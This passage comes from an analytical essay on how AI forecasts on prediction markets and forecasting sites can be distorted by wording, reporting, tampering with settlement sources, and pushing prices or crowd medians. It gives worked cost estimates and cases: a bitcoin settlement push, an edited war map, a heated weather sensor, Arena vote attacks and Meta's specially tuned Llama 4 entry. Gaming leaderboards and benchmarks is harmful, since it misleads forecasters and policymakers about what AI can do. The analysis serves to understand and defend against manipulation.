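Sarma and colleagues at RAND note that criteria like these are less demanding than many definitions of AGI. Neither question has a condition about jobs or the economy, and a system could meet every condition and still be unable to run a project for a month. But the criteria are more demanding in one respect, because a system has to meet all of them. If an AI did most of the world's office work, the harder question would stay open until the AI could also build the car. The forecast date therefore depends on the last condition to be met, which for the harder question may well be robotics.

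Instead of a demonstration, the judges can accept a credible, confident statement by the developer that its system could meet the criteria, so a company's willingness to make that statement can affect the date. During 2025 the median forecast for the harder question was in the early 2030s, and readers commonly took it as the year when AI would match humans at everything.

A Polymarket contract on whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI depends even more on the developer. Such an announcement could have legal and commercial consequences for the company. The price forecasts what OpenAI will find it useful to say, so a low price is compatible with any view of how capable its models are.

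Polymarket uses a public leaderboard to settle its monthly markets on which company has the "best" AI model. The leaderboard ranks models by the votes of visitors to its site, who compare two anonymous answers and pick the one they prefer. A company can therefore lead because people like its model's style, even if a competitor's model is better at research or programming. In 2025, Polymarket's rules broke ties by alphabetical order of company name. This rule was clear, but it would have placed Google above xAI on equal scores regardless of which model was better.

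Release dates can also be ambiguous, because companies often give a model to a few customers weeks before the public gets it. The rules of Polymarket's GPT-5 market counted an open beta as a release but not a closed one. Polymarket was less careful with a market on whether it would launch its own US platform before the end of 2025, on which traders bet more than $59 million. That November it let in a small group of testers. The dispute over whether this made the platform "live" went to a vote, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025). Polymarket controlled the event, the wording and any clarification, which is roughly the position an AI company would be in if it ran a market on its own releases.

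Even a question with a numerical answer can go wrong because of its starting value. In December 2024 Ajeya Cotra, who writes on AI for Planned Obsolescence, took part in a survey by a team called Sage on what AI would achieve in 2025. She forecast that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) would be about $17 billion in December 2025. Sage resolved the question at about $30.5 billion.

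Cotra's forecast of about $17 billion was far too low on the question Sage resolved. She believes she reached it by multiplying Sage's figure for 2024, about $4.5 billion, by the growth she expected, which implies a factor of 3.8. A friend who looked into it thought the 2024 figure should have been about $6.4 billion. The same factor would then have given about $24 billion and cut her error by more than half. She had also misread the question as asking for total revenue over the year, which came out very close to her forecast.

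LEAP's electricity question carries a similar risk because its starting value was the institute's own estimate. If that estimate was too low, the 2030 forecast is probably too low as well, and the error wouldn't show up as disagreement among the experts because they all saw the same number.

### From the answer to the headline

Reporting can also change what a forecast means. LEAP's first survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The institute's report and a forum post then presented the answers as probabilities, so the average expert appeared to see a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

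Critics objected in November 2025 that a share of votes isn't a probability. An election model may predict that a candidate will win 55% of the vote and has an 85% chance of winning. The two can also differ in LEAP. An expert may be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 20% of her colleagues to describe it as slow, 60% as moderate and 20% as rapid. She would then answer 20% for rapid progress, although she thinks it has no chance of happening.

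The two numbers match only if the panel is certain to be unanimous. Strictly, an expected vote share is the probability that a panellist picked at random in 2030 will choose the scenario, which is meaningful but unsuitable for a headline.

One of the report's co-authors, who was not speaking officially for the institute, initially defended the presentation, arguing that asking people to predict the panel's later judgment draws on the wisdom of the crowd and lets the institute pay for accuracy on a question that no dataset can settle. Both points are reasonable defences of the question, but they don't justify how the report described the answers. By 2 December the institute had rewritten the passage. The new wording is that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that AI most closely resembles the rapid scenario, and the forum post has the same correction. The correction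 took three weeks, which is quick by academic standards, but anyone who had already copied the 23% figure would have had to notice the change.

The critics also disliked the choice of scenarios. In the slowest one, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee, so someone who expected almost no progress had no suitable option. The co-author replied that respondents had to choose the best match, which covers outcomes beyond either end of the scale, and that some people had complained that the slow scenario had already come true. He agreed that the published results should include the words "best matching". The programming part of the slowest scenario looks much less ambitious in late 2026 than it did to the critics a year earlier.

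Wording can have a far larger effect than this. In the large expert survey that RAND reviewed, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 69 years earlier than the median date for automating every occupation. Most people would expect the two dates to be close, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks, and the gap surprised the survey's organisers.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when they replied with a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower, when they filled in a "1 in X" chance after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. The co-author responded that people have particular trouble expressing very small probabilities, so the result shouldn't count against survey questions in general, and said LEAP was testing its own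 questions for such effects. This is a better defense of LEAP's forecasts on self-driving cars than of its forecasts on catastrophe, because its estimate of 0.08% for an AI catastrophe by 2030 under slow progress is in the range where the answer format may matter most.

Good Judgment complained that a summary left things out. In February 2026 the institute published LEAP's fifth survey, which asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. The institute's blog post called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting.

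According to Good Judgment, the full report gives a different impression. Many superforecasters who chose an early date also thought that passing the test wouldn't mean much. The human score to beat comes from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many of the questions are about weather, sports or financial data, where quick access to data matters more than judgment.

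ForecastBench also tests several new AI entries every two weeks, so the chance that at least one passes the bar by luck grows over time. For illustration, if each of 50 entries had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, there would be a 92% chance that at least one did. A forecaster could therefore expect an early date without expecting AI to be better at forecasting by then.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a commercial reason to play down the idea that AI will soon replace them. The blog post also said the milestone's significance was "debated", so the dispute is more about emphasis than accuracy. But later summaries rarely keep such qualifications. A policy brief that copied 2028, 2030 and 2033 from the blog post would quote the survey correctly, but its readers would still take the dates as forecasts of when AI will have better judgment than the best humans,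 a claim many respondents had taken care not to make.

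## Tampering with the data that settles a question

A platform can word a question clearly and apply its rules honestly but still reach a false answer if somebody has tampered with the measurement the rules rely on. Event contracts can make such tampering profitable. Suppose Anna buys 10,000 YES contracts at 3 cents each, for $300, and each pays $1 if the question resolves YES. If she can raise the chance of that from 3% to 90%, she gains $8,700 on average. Tampering is worthwhile to her if this gain outweighs the expense of reaching the source and the risk of punishment. The gain depends on how many contracts she can buy, while the expense and risk depend on the source, which may be one thermometer or a few seconds of trading.

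### Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contract

The most detailed evidence concerns Polymarket contracts that cover consecutive five-minute windows and pay $1 if bitcoin's price is at least as high at the end of the window as at the start. The data provider Chainlink supplies both prices by combining prices from many exchanges, and until August 2026 Polymarket used a single reading at each end. The price on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, usually stays within a few hundredths of a percent of Chainlink's, so a trader who moved Binance's price just before the window closed could change who won the bet.

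*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) models such a trader. An asset will be worth either $1 more or $1 less than the strike, the level that decides the bet, with equal probability. Two orders reach the market for the asset itself, one early and one just before settlement. In the paper's numerical example, an ordinary order comes from someone who knows the true value 30% of the time, and otherwise from someone trading at random. A dealer sees each order but not who sent it, and adjusts the price by what such an order implies on average about the asset's value. The manipulator doesn't know that value, but she has bought a YES contract for 50 cents and can place the last order.

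If the early order is a buy, the price rises to 30 cents above the strike. Her contract will pay, so she does nothing. If it is a sell, the price falls to 30 cents below the strike and her contract is about to expire worthless. She then buys the asset, which lifts the price to about 3 cents below the strike. The settlement price contains a little random noise, so the contract then has a 37% chance of paying. She overpays for the asset by about 27 cents to add 37 cents to the contract's expected value. Averaged over both cases, she makes about 5 cents per contract.

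She can't do this every time, because a dealer who expects it will discount late buy orders, and her push will then move the price less. In the example she takes part in only about 4% of rounds, but she still harms ordinary YES buyers who never trade with her. Because the dealer also reacts less to genuine late buying, these buyers' contracts pay 47% of the time instead of 50%, although they still cost 50 cents. The manipulator keeps only part of what the buyers lose. The rest covers the cost of her push or goes to the dealer on the prediction market.

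The trading records fit this account. The contract went live on 12 February 2026. In a typical window, volume was about 105,000 contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of bitcoin on Binance. Yet Dai and colleagues found that one-sided trading on Binance in the last ten seconds, measured relative to the rest of the window, was 50% higher than before Polymarket offered such contracts. In the 6% of windows where the contract still traded between 40 and 60 cents with ten seconds left, the increase was 3.9 times as large as in the others. The price then reversed about a quarter of its final move within ten seconds, whereas a move caused by real news would have lasted.

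They flagged the tenth of windows with the most lopsided late trading and used the public blockchain to add up each wallet's profits and losses. In those 1,613 windows, all from one contract over eight weeks, 821 of the 243,155 wallets made $8.2 million. Market makers, who quote prices to both sides, lost $0.6 million, and everyone else lost $7.6 million. When the late trading ran against a side priced at 90 cents or more, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in ordinary windows.

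The wallets classed as manipulators' were bound to show a profit in the flagged windows, because a wallet was included only if it had traded in at least five of them and made at least $2,000 there. Some of the owners may have been lucky. The 34% does not prove intent either, since a large late trade on real news would also overturn a favourite. The concentration of trading in undecided windows, followed by the price reversal, is stronger evidence.

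Deliberate pushing of the price is by far the most likely explanation, although the evidence doesn't identify a person. Market makers who had sold contracts might have bought bitcoin to offset their risk, but their exposure builds up steadily through the window, while the buying came in a burst at the end. Late trading also overturned many windows in which one side was nearly certain to win, when market makers have almost nothing to offset.

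Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract used the same kind of single reading, but the jump in the last ten seconds was only 7%, with no detectable effect on the price. Bitcoin has more time to drift away from the strike over a longer window, so a push of a given size rarely changes the winner.

Polymarket announced a new settlement rule a month after the paper first appeared and two weeks after Bloomberg reported on it. Since 14 August 2026 the five-minute contract has settled on the average price over 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds moves that average by only a sixth as much, and the extra trading in undecided windows disappeared. The 921 wallets that met the same profit test in the 79 days before the switch had made $7.4 million in flagged windows. In the 79 days from 14 August they made $8,000. Dai and colleagues had picked these wallets for their past profits, so some fall was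 likely anyway. They also looked for traders spreading their pushes over the whole minute, and found little sign of it.

### Cases outside finance

In 2025 Polymarket settled many bets on the war in Ukraine using a map that the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, updates daily. By mid-November the platform had nearly 100 open markets on the war, with almost $100 million at stake, according to Meduza (2025). 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that on 15 November somebody edited the map to show a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad. A market on the town's capture paid out, and the advance then vanished from the map. Traders had put $1.3 million into that market, and a few stood to make as much as 33,000%, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket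 payout*. That return implies they paid about a third of a cent per contract.

In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), the institute confirmed that the edit was unauthorised and apologised. It now puts a note on the map while its staff are making changes. The day after the statement, it removed a researcher's name from its website. A source told Responsible Statecraft that he had been fired, which the institute did not confirm. The evidence establishes that the map data was false, but not that the editor was linked to the winning bets. The institute says it never agreed to let anyone settle bets with its maps, but it now has to protect them from bettors.

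The suspected tampering in Paris needed no inside access. Polymarket settled bets on the city's daily temperature with a single sensor near the edge of Charles de Gaulle airport. On 6 April 2026 the sensor's reading rose 4°C in twelve minutes and passed 22°C, while other sources showed no such jump. According to Euronews (2026), one user made almost €30,000 by betting on more than 21°C when forecasts pointed to 18°C. Craig dates a second spike to 15 April, while Euronews dates it to 19 April.

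Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that Météo-France, the national weather service, examined the data and the station before complaining to the airport police of tampering. Michigan Public adds that the trader deleted the account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. The police were still investigating in late April, and the use of a hair dryer or a lighter was still only a rumour. The physical evidence for tampering looks good, but none of these reports names a culprit. If the market had settled on the median of several stations, heating a single sensor would have been useless.

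A bettor can also put pressure on the person who writes the source. On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of the Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the town of Beit Shemesh. Polymarket users had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and under the rules an intercepted missile didn't count. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill me*, Fabian (2026) says that strangers asked him to change the story to say the missile had been intercepted, that someone circulated a forged email in which he agreed to do so, and that an acquaintance of another journalist offered that journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian.

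Fabian then received messages that described his family and threatened his life. One sender said he was about to cost a group of bettors $900,000. The attempt to get the report changed failed because the reporter refused. He went to the police, and Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved.

### The sources that settle AI questions

Questions about AI usually depend on one of four kinds of source:

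| Source | Who could move it | Likely cost | What is established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public leaderboard | Voters, AI companies, the site's operator | About a thousand votes, or the work of tuning a special model | A company entered a specially tuned model; vote attacks in simulation |
| Benchmark score | The company that trains the model, whoever runs the test | Extra test runs, or training on similar questions | Opportunity |
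| Time-horizon estimate | The evaluator's staff, the company that supplies the model | The result of a few long tasks | Opportunity |
| Company announcement | The company's leaders | The legal and commercial price of a statement | Opportunity |

The visitor-voted leaderboard behind the markets on the "best" AI model is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. The site gives each model a skill score θ, choosing the scores so that the formula

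P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

fits the recorded votes as closely as possible. In November 2026 the markets on that month's winner had drawn about $1.95 million on two venues, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model*.

Those markets share a weakness with the old bitcoin contract because they settle on a single reading of the source. Polymarket's rules for November 2025, which the data site Struct reproduces, used the table at noon Eastern time on the 30th. They specified the ranking without "style control", a setting that adjusts for how answers are formatted. A similar market the month before used the ranking with style control, so two markets on the best model could have had different winners. However, a score built from thousands of votes is hard to move in ten seconds, unlike a bitcoin price.

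An attacker with more time could promote a model by voting. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that this would take roughly a thousand votes if the site had no defences against bots. At a minute per vote, that is about 17 hours of work. The researchers tested this offline, not on the real rankings. They told Arena about it in August 2024 and helped design its defences.

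Reversing a few votes can be enough to change which model ranks first when the top models are nearly tied. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) changed the top-ranked model in a set of 57,477 Arena votes by reversing three of them. But they could see every vote and pick the most influential ones, whereas a visitor to the site can't edit old votes or choose which models are compared. Random changes barely affected the ranking. Across their datasets, putting one model ahead of another by more than the margin of error took on average 13 times as many changes as swapping their order.

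AI companies have easier ways to influence the ranking, and they want to rank high whether or not anyone is betting. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If a score has a typical margin of error of 20 points either way, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high by luck alone. Singh and colleagues also found that training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, and that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

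Arena replied that any company may submit as many versions as it likes, subject to capacity, and that larger labs naturally submit more. Even if this policy is fair, choosing the best of many scores still biases the result upward.

In April 2025, Meta went beyond picking a lucky score and entered a version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard that was customised to appeal to human voters, according to a statement by the site's operators that Willison (2025) quotes. The operators said Meta should have made this clearer. The ordinary version performed significantly worse when it was added, The Decoder reports. This is the clearest established case of gaming a source that settles forecasting questions about AI, and its purpose was evidently publicity.

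Arena has since tightened its rules. A company must now confirm in writing that the model it tests before release is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Under its policy as updated in April 2026, Arena lists a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes, and marks scores from before a model's release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. New votes should remove most of the luck from a best-of-27 score, but a model trained to please Arena's voters would keep its advantage.

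The operator has influence too, even if it acts in good faith. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had silently dropped out of Arena's comparisons, and Oyarhoseini and colleagues showed that removing an influential model can change the order of many others.

Companies that test their own models can select benchmark scores in the same way. If a model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs will average about 3 points above its typical score. That is enough to lift a model that usually scores 72% past the 75% threshold in the LEAP panel's question about FrontierMath. A rule that names an independent tester and uses the average of several runs would remove most of that gain.

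Time-horizon estimates come from evaluators such as METR, a US non-profit. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. If an evaluator has only ten tasks of around 16 hours, a model that solves five has a horizon of about 16 hours, and one that solves four falls short. A disputed result on one task could then settle a market. The evaluator's staff would have the best opportunity to tamper, while a company could influence the date of a result by delaying access to its model.

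When a company's own announcement settles a question, the company can change the outcome without falsifying anything, and averaging can't prevent this. A false claim to have built AGI would seriously harm the company, but it may lose almost nothing by releasing a model a day before or after a deadline.

Forecasters who expect gaming will include it in their forecasts before it happens. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of honestly reaching a score by the deadline, and there is a 10% chance that its developer will game the test if the model would otherwise fall short. A well-calibrated forecast would then give the published result a 37% chance of reaching that score, which is 7 points too high as a forecast of what AI will be able to do.

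## Pushing a price or a crowd median

Someone who wants an AI forecast to read higher or lower can manipulate the forecast itself without tampering with the source that settles the question. She can buy contracts on a market until the price reaches the number she wants, or open extra accounts on a forecasting website to shift the median. She benefits from influencing people who read the figure before the question resolves, so she may be willing to lose money on the bet. How much money or effort this takes depends on how the platform combines trades or forecasts into one number, and how long the change lasts depends on whether anyone has a reason to reverse it.

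### What it costs to move a price

The cost is easiest to work out on a market where a program always takes the other side of a trade. The standard design is the logarithmic market scoring rule, devised by the economist Robin Hanson. The operator chooses an amount b that sets how hard the price is to move. Raising the YES price from p to q then costs

b × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q)),

where ln is the natural logarithm, and gives the buyer

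b × [ln(q ÷ (1 − q)) − ln(p ÷ (1 − p))]

contracts. With b = $1,000, moving the price from 10% to 30% costs about $251 and buys 1,350 contracts. If 10% was right, those contracts are worth $135 on average, so the buyer expects to lose about $116. Doubling b doubles all of these figures. Manifold's rule gives similar results. In a pool that began with 1,000 shares of each kind, the same move would cost about 321 units and lose 142 on average.

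The $116 is also the expected profit for someone who undoes the push. A trader who knows that 10% was right can spend $1,099 on NO contracts, bring the price back to 10%, and expect to receive $1,215. That gain of about 11% is excellent if the question resolves next week, but over four years it comes to 2.5% a year, less than government debt pays in the earlier examples. With the interest and failure rates used there, nobody gains by pushing the price back below about 26%, so most of the push would stay.

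On Kalshi and Polymarket, which use order books, the cost of pushing a price depends on the offers between the current price and the target. Polymarket's old order books aren't public, so Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, used 173.7 million trades made in 2024 and 2025. For each contract, they measured how far the price typically moved per dollar of net buying, excluding sudden jumps, and scaled the result to a five-point move. They found a measurable effect in 43% of 11,898 contracts. Among those, a five-point move was associated with a median of $21,773 of net buying. The median was $110,183 for sport and $8,144 for technology, the category nearest to AI.

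A manipulator doesn't lose all of that money, because she still owns the contracts. If she spends $8,144 pushing a price from 10% to 15%, she gets about 65,000 contracts at an average of 12.5 cents. If 10% was right, she loses about $1,600 on average. Spending the same amount to push a price from 50% to 55% loses her about $390 on average if 50% was right. Both loss estimates may be too low, because news probably helped cause some of the moves that Ibrahim and Zaki measured, and a manipulator would have to move the price without it.

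### What it costs to move a median

Suppose 200 people have answered a question on a website that publishes an unweighted median, and someone adds 40 accounts that all forecast near the top of the range. The median moves to the 60th percentile of the original 200 forecasts. In general, adding k such accounts to N honest forecasters moves the median to percentile 50 + 50k/N of the honest forecasts.

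This changes the published figure more when the forecasters disagree more. On the LEAP panel's question about AI's share of US electricity in 2030, the median was 7% and the 75th percentile was 10%, so the 60th percentile would be about 8%. A false account that enters 12% raises the median as much as one that enters 99%, and is much harder to spot.

Recency weighting reduces the number of accounts an attacker needs. Under Metaculus's formula, which gives the newest forecasts the most weight, five accounts that forecast last move the published figure about as much as 40 would under a plain median. Nineteen such accounts outweigh the other 200 people combined and can set the figure to any value. With 1,500 honest forecasters, 53 accounts are enough.

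The effect fades as other people update. Once 20 of the original 200 have entered new forecasts, the 19 accounts hold about a quarter of the weight instead of half. That might take a day on a question in the news, but the false figure could last for weeks on a quiet question about 2040. The attacker can also enter her forecasts again.

Checks on accounts are therefore the main defence. A website can ask for proof of identity, ignore new accounts, or give more weight to people with good records. If an account needs 20 scored forecasts before it counts, an attacker with 19 accounts needs 380 and has to wait for those questions to resolve. This would have deterred most people a few years ago, but it is a weaker obstacle now that AI forecasters can answer hundreds of questions cheaply and well.

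A recruited panel is much harder to move because outsiders can't join it uninvited, so an attacker would have to persuade existing members. Each member who switches from below the median to above it has the same effect as two new forecasters. Moving the median to the current 60th percentile among the 277 experts who answered LEAP's electricity question would therefore take about 28 of them. LEAP's reweighting would change that number somewhat, but the attacker would still have to trust many experts to keep the scheme secret.

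### Election markets that recovered

Economists who think manipulation does little harm point out that other traders profit from a manipulator's losses. In the model in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009), other traders don't know what price the manipulator wants. The more uncertain they are, the more an informed trader can earn, so more people become informed and the price can become more accurate on average. This requires traders who can find out the truth without spending too much time or money, which is hard for a question about AI in 2040.

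Elections provide most of the historical evidence. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, studied betting in New York between 1880 and 1944, when party operatives bet openly and newspapers printed the odds. They used 3,701 daily odds to look for the effects of 46 newspaper accusations, of which 19 alleged a real attempt to move the odds and 27 alleged sham bets or bluffs. In presidential races, the odds jumped about 3.5 points on the day of an alleged attempt and returned to their earlier range within two days. The alleged shams and bluffs had little or no effect. The effects of alleged attempts by Democrats lasted longer when the data included state and city races.

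An accusation doesn't prove that someone deliberately moved the odds, and a newspaper may have made one because the odds had moved. The 2004 case is clearer. On 15 October that year, a single trader on TradeSports, a Dublin site, drove the contract on George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 in about three minutes. The price was statistically back to normal five minutes after the attack began. The attack cost about $20,000 and got into the Wall Street Journal, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. Rhode and Strumpf accept that the attack worked if the trader wanted publicity.

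They also ran an experiment on the University of Iowa's market for the 2000 presidential election. They made 11 planned trades worth $3,116, about 2% of all trading, and used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which candidate to back. They traded in the evening, when few people were watching, so the pushes would have a good chance of lasting. Half of the average effect disappeared within two hours and all of it within twelve.

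These markets had advantages that AI markets lack. Many people followed the elections closely, polls gave traders in 2000 and 2004 an independent check, and the results were only weeks or months away. The Iowa market also limited each investor to $500. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that much of the evidence for accurate prediction markets comes from markets with tight limits on individual positions. Polymarket has no such limits.

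### Two very large bettors

In 2012, one trader on Intrade, an Irish site that closed the following year, bet heavily on Mitt Romney to beat Barack Obama and lost almost $6.9 million. *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) uses a record of every transaction to show that this trader supplied about a quarter of all the money bet on Romney, and a third in the last two weeks.

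On the afternoon of election day, Intrade's order book held bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at prices from 28 to 30, and a matching set of offers to sell Obama contracts at 70 to 71. Intrade's price hardly moved for several hours, while the price on Betfair, a rival exchange, rose in Obama's favour. The trader spent more than $375,000 in 90 minutes to hold Intrade's price in place. The trader stopped at about 9pm Eastern time, as polls closed in Colorado, the last swing state to finish voting, and Intrade's price jumped to Betfair's.

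Rothschild and Sethi think the most likely motive was to keep up donations, morale and turnout, though they couldn't rule out a sincere belief in Romney. A sincere believer could have bought the same bet more cheaply on Betfair, although it was awkward for Americans to use. The timing also fits manipulation better, since someone who only wanted to win the bet had no reason to stop betting when the polls closed.

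The push moved the price for hours but probably changed nothing else. Observers noticed the strange order book that afternoon, and anyone could see the gap between Intrade's price and Betfair's. Over the whole campaign, Intrade's forecasts were about as good as those of the best poll-based models. A rich trader could therefore distort the market at the moments that mattered to him without ruining its overall record, so a good record is only weak evidence that its price was accurate on a particular afternoon.

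In 2024, a French trader known as Théo bet more than $45 million on Donald Trump through four Polymarket accounts, according to Bloomberg's *Election-Betting Site Polymarket Says Trump Whale Identified as French Trader* (2024). He held about 25% of the contracts on Trump winning the Electoral College and more than 40% of those on Trump winning the popular vote, Sherwood News reported. He couldn't have sold them without crashing the price. Researchers later linked him to as many as 11 accounts and put his profit at more than $85 million, according to Business Insider.

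Many people suspected him of trying to make Trump look like the winner. He told the Wall Street Journal that "my intent is just making money" (Fortune, 2024). The Block reported that Polymarket investigated and found no evidence of manipulation. Polymarket had an interest in that finding, but the finding is probably right, because he kept his contracts to the end and would have lost most of his liquid wealth if Trump had lost.

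Although he was honest and the market traded nearly $3.7 billion over the campaign, readers who took its price for the view of a crowd were partly reading the view of one man. His win doesn't settle whether he improved the forecast, since a single election can't show whether a 60% forecast was good or lucky.

### Experiments where the push lasted

In 2006, Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter ran laboratory markets in which each trader had part of the information needed to work out an asset's value, and paid some traders extra if the median price was high. The others knew which way these manipulators were pushing and allowed for it, and the price stayed accurate. A later experiment, which Oprea and Porter helped design, added observers who tried to predict the asset's value from the market. Manipulators didn't make those predictions worse.

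Porter then helped design a harder test and got the opposite result. In Deck, Lin and Porter's *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (2011), eight traders bought and sold an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each had a private clue that was right two-thirds of the time. In most rounds of one session, they faced a manipulator who knew the true value, held a third of all the money, and was paid only according to how wrong a group of watching forecasters were. In two sessions without manipulators, the correlation between the average price and the best estimate from all the clues was 0.69 and 0.59. With manipulators, it was 0.02, so the price had lost essentially all its information.

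Deck and colleagues deliberately favoured the manipulator and ran only one session of each type, so their result shows only what is possible. But their manipulator, who had a third of the money and no interest in trading profit, fairly represents a well-funded campaign in a small market. They also found that standing bids and offers remained informative after trade prices no longer were, though this is little help to readers who see only one percentage.

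The experiment closest to the AI case is Rasooly and Rozzi's *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), which randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets, many of them about AI, to three groups. They bet the price up five points in one group, bet it down five points in another, and did nothing in the third. They skipped any market where moving the price would have cost more than 200 units of play money, worth $2 in charitable donations at the time.

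The gap between the raised and lowered markets shrank from ten points to about 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. More than half of that correction came in the first week. The half of markets with more traders reversed 33% of the push within a week, compared with 17% for the other half. Markets whose question was also on Metaculus reversed 47% in a week, compared with 23% for those whose question was not, although that difference was only weakly significant.

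This is partly because correcting these markets paid almost nothing. Undoing a $2 push near 50% earns about ten cents on average. In late 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi tried again on 110 Manifold markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars, spending $15.72 a trade to push prices by four points. Prices in the raised markets were still higher on average at the end, about six days later. Even in these markets, correcting a typical push earned less than a dollar.

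Their simulations suggest another cause, which matters more for AI. If traders are unsure and treat the price as evidence, a false price changes their beliefs and they stop trading against it. In the extreme case where they believe only the price, it does not recover at all. The market is hard to move if traders already agree on the right answer, as they can in the last weeks of an election, when they have polls to go by. Experts on AGI give dates decades apart, so a trader who sees a price move from 30% to 35% has little basis for calling it wrong.

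Rasooly and Rozzi also suspect that their pushes lasted because they were small enough to look plausible. That would explain much of the conflict with Rhode and Strumpf, who studied a 2004 attacker who moved a price by 44 points and made the error obvious. If they are right, someone who wants to mislead policymakers may do better with a small push than a large one.

### Trades with oneself

Readers often judge a price by its trading volume, which a trader can inflate without taking any risk. If Anna owns two accounts, she can sell 1,000 contracts from one to the other and back again. Her total holdings are unchanged, but the recorded volume has risen by 2,000 contracts. This is wash trading, which US law prohibits.

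Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, look for wash trading by examining which accounts trade with each other. An earlier version of their study estimated that about 25% of Polymarket's volume over three years was artificial, according to Gizmodo's *Study Finds Around a Quarter of Polymarket Trades Are Fake*. The researchers told Fortune (2025) that the figures are estimates and not definitive. Some honest strategies, such as automated market making, look much like wash trading to an outside observer.

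Wash trading doesn't always move a price, but it can change the one Polymarket displays, because the site shows the last trade when bids and offers are far apart. If the highest bid is 20 cents and the lowest offer is 60, a trader with two accounts can offer a contract at 55 cents from one, buy it with the other, and make the site show 55%. The only risk is that someone else buys the contract first.

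### What an AI forecast would cost

AI markets are small by these platforms' standards. Asterisk's analysis of trading up to March 2026 counted "some dozens" of them on Kalshi and Polymarket, with $25 million of volume on which company would have the top model by a given date. Théo alone bet nearly twice that on one election. If a quarter of the $25 million were wash trading, which nobody has measured for AI markets, about $19 million would be real. The analysis's author thinks these markets are too poor to help anyone make a decision. He runs a company that sells AI forecasts and so competes with them, but the low volumes support his view.

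Total volume also overstates how hard a price is to move, because it counts every past trade, while a manipulator only has to buy the offers standing today. The markets on November 2026's best model had drawn $1.95 million in volume, but Ibrahim and Zaki's median for technology suggests that thousands of dollars could be enough to shift them.

The figures below are rough estimates of what a lobbyist would pay. The market figures assume that 10% was the right price, and the 30-day figure also assumes that other traders undo half of the push every day.

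| Target | What the push takes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Small Manifold market, five points | Up to $2 of play money | Cents |
| Typical Polymarket technology contract, 10% to 15%, once | About $8,000 | About $1,600 |
| The same contract, held at 15% for 30 days | About $130,000 | About $35,000 |
| Recency-weighted median of 200 forecasters | 19 accounts that forecast last | Time and website points |
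| Panel of 277 experts, to the 60th percentile | About 28 cooperating experts | Bribes and the risk of exposure |

A lobbyist who wants journalists to cite the price would need to put up more money. Ibrahim and Zaki found that news articles cited only about 1.4% of sudden price moves within a week. Moving a price five points took about $5,000 in the least prominent fifth of markets, where the chance of a citation was 0.55%, and $57,000 in the most prominent fifth, where the chance was 6.9%. Dividing the cost by the chance of a citation gives $0.7 million to $1 million per citation at every level of prominence, though the trader could recover much of that money by selling the contracts. In technology, as in some other categories, price moves didn't reliably go with more citations, perhaps because reporters cover product launches directly.

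The $1 million figure shouldn't reassure readers of policy briefings, because a lobbyist who wants to quote a price in her own briefing only has to move it long enough to take a screenshot. On a thinly traded AI contract, that would probably cost less than her fee for writing the briefing.

Rasooly and Rozzi deliberately pushed many AI forecasts in their experiment, but they did it for research and said so. The suspected manipulators in the election cases had political reasons, and somebody with a stake in AI regulation could have similar ones. In technology markets that also appeared in the news, Ibrahim and Zaki counted 868 weeks with a sudden move of five points or more on one-sided trading. Their method can't distinguish manipulation from trading by people who have read the news or know something the public doesn't.

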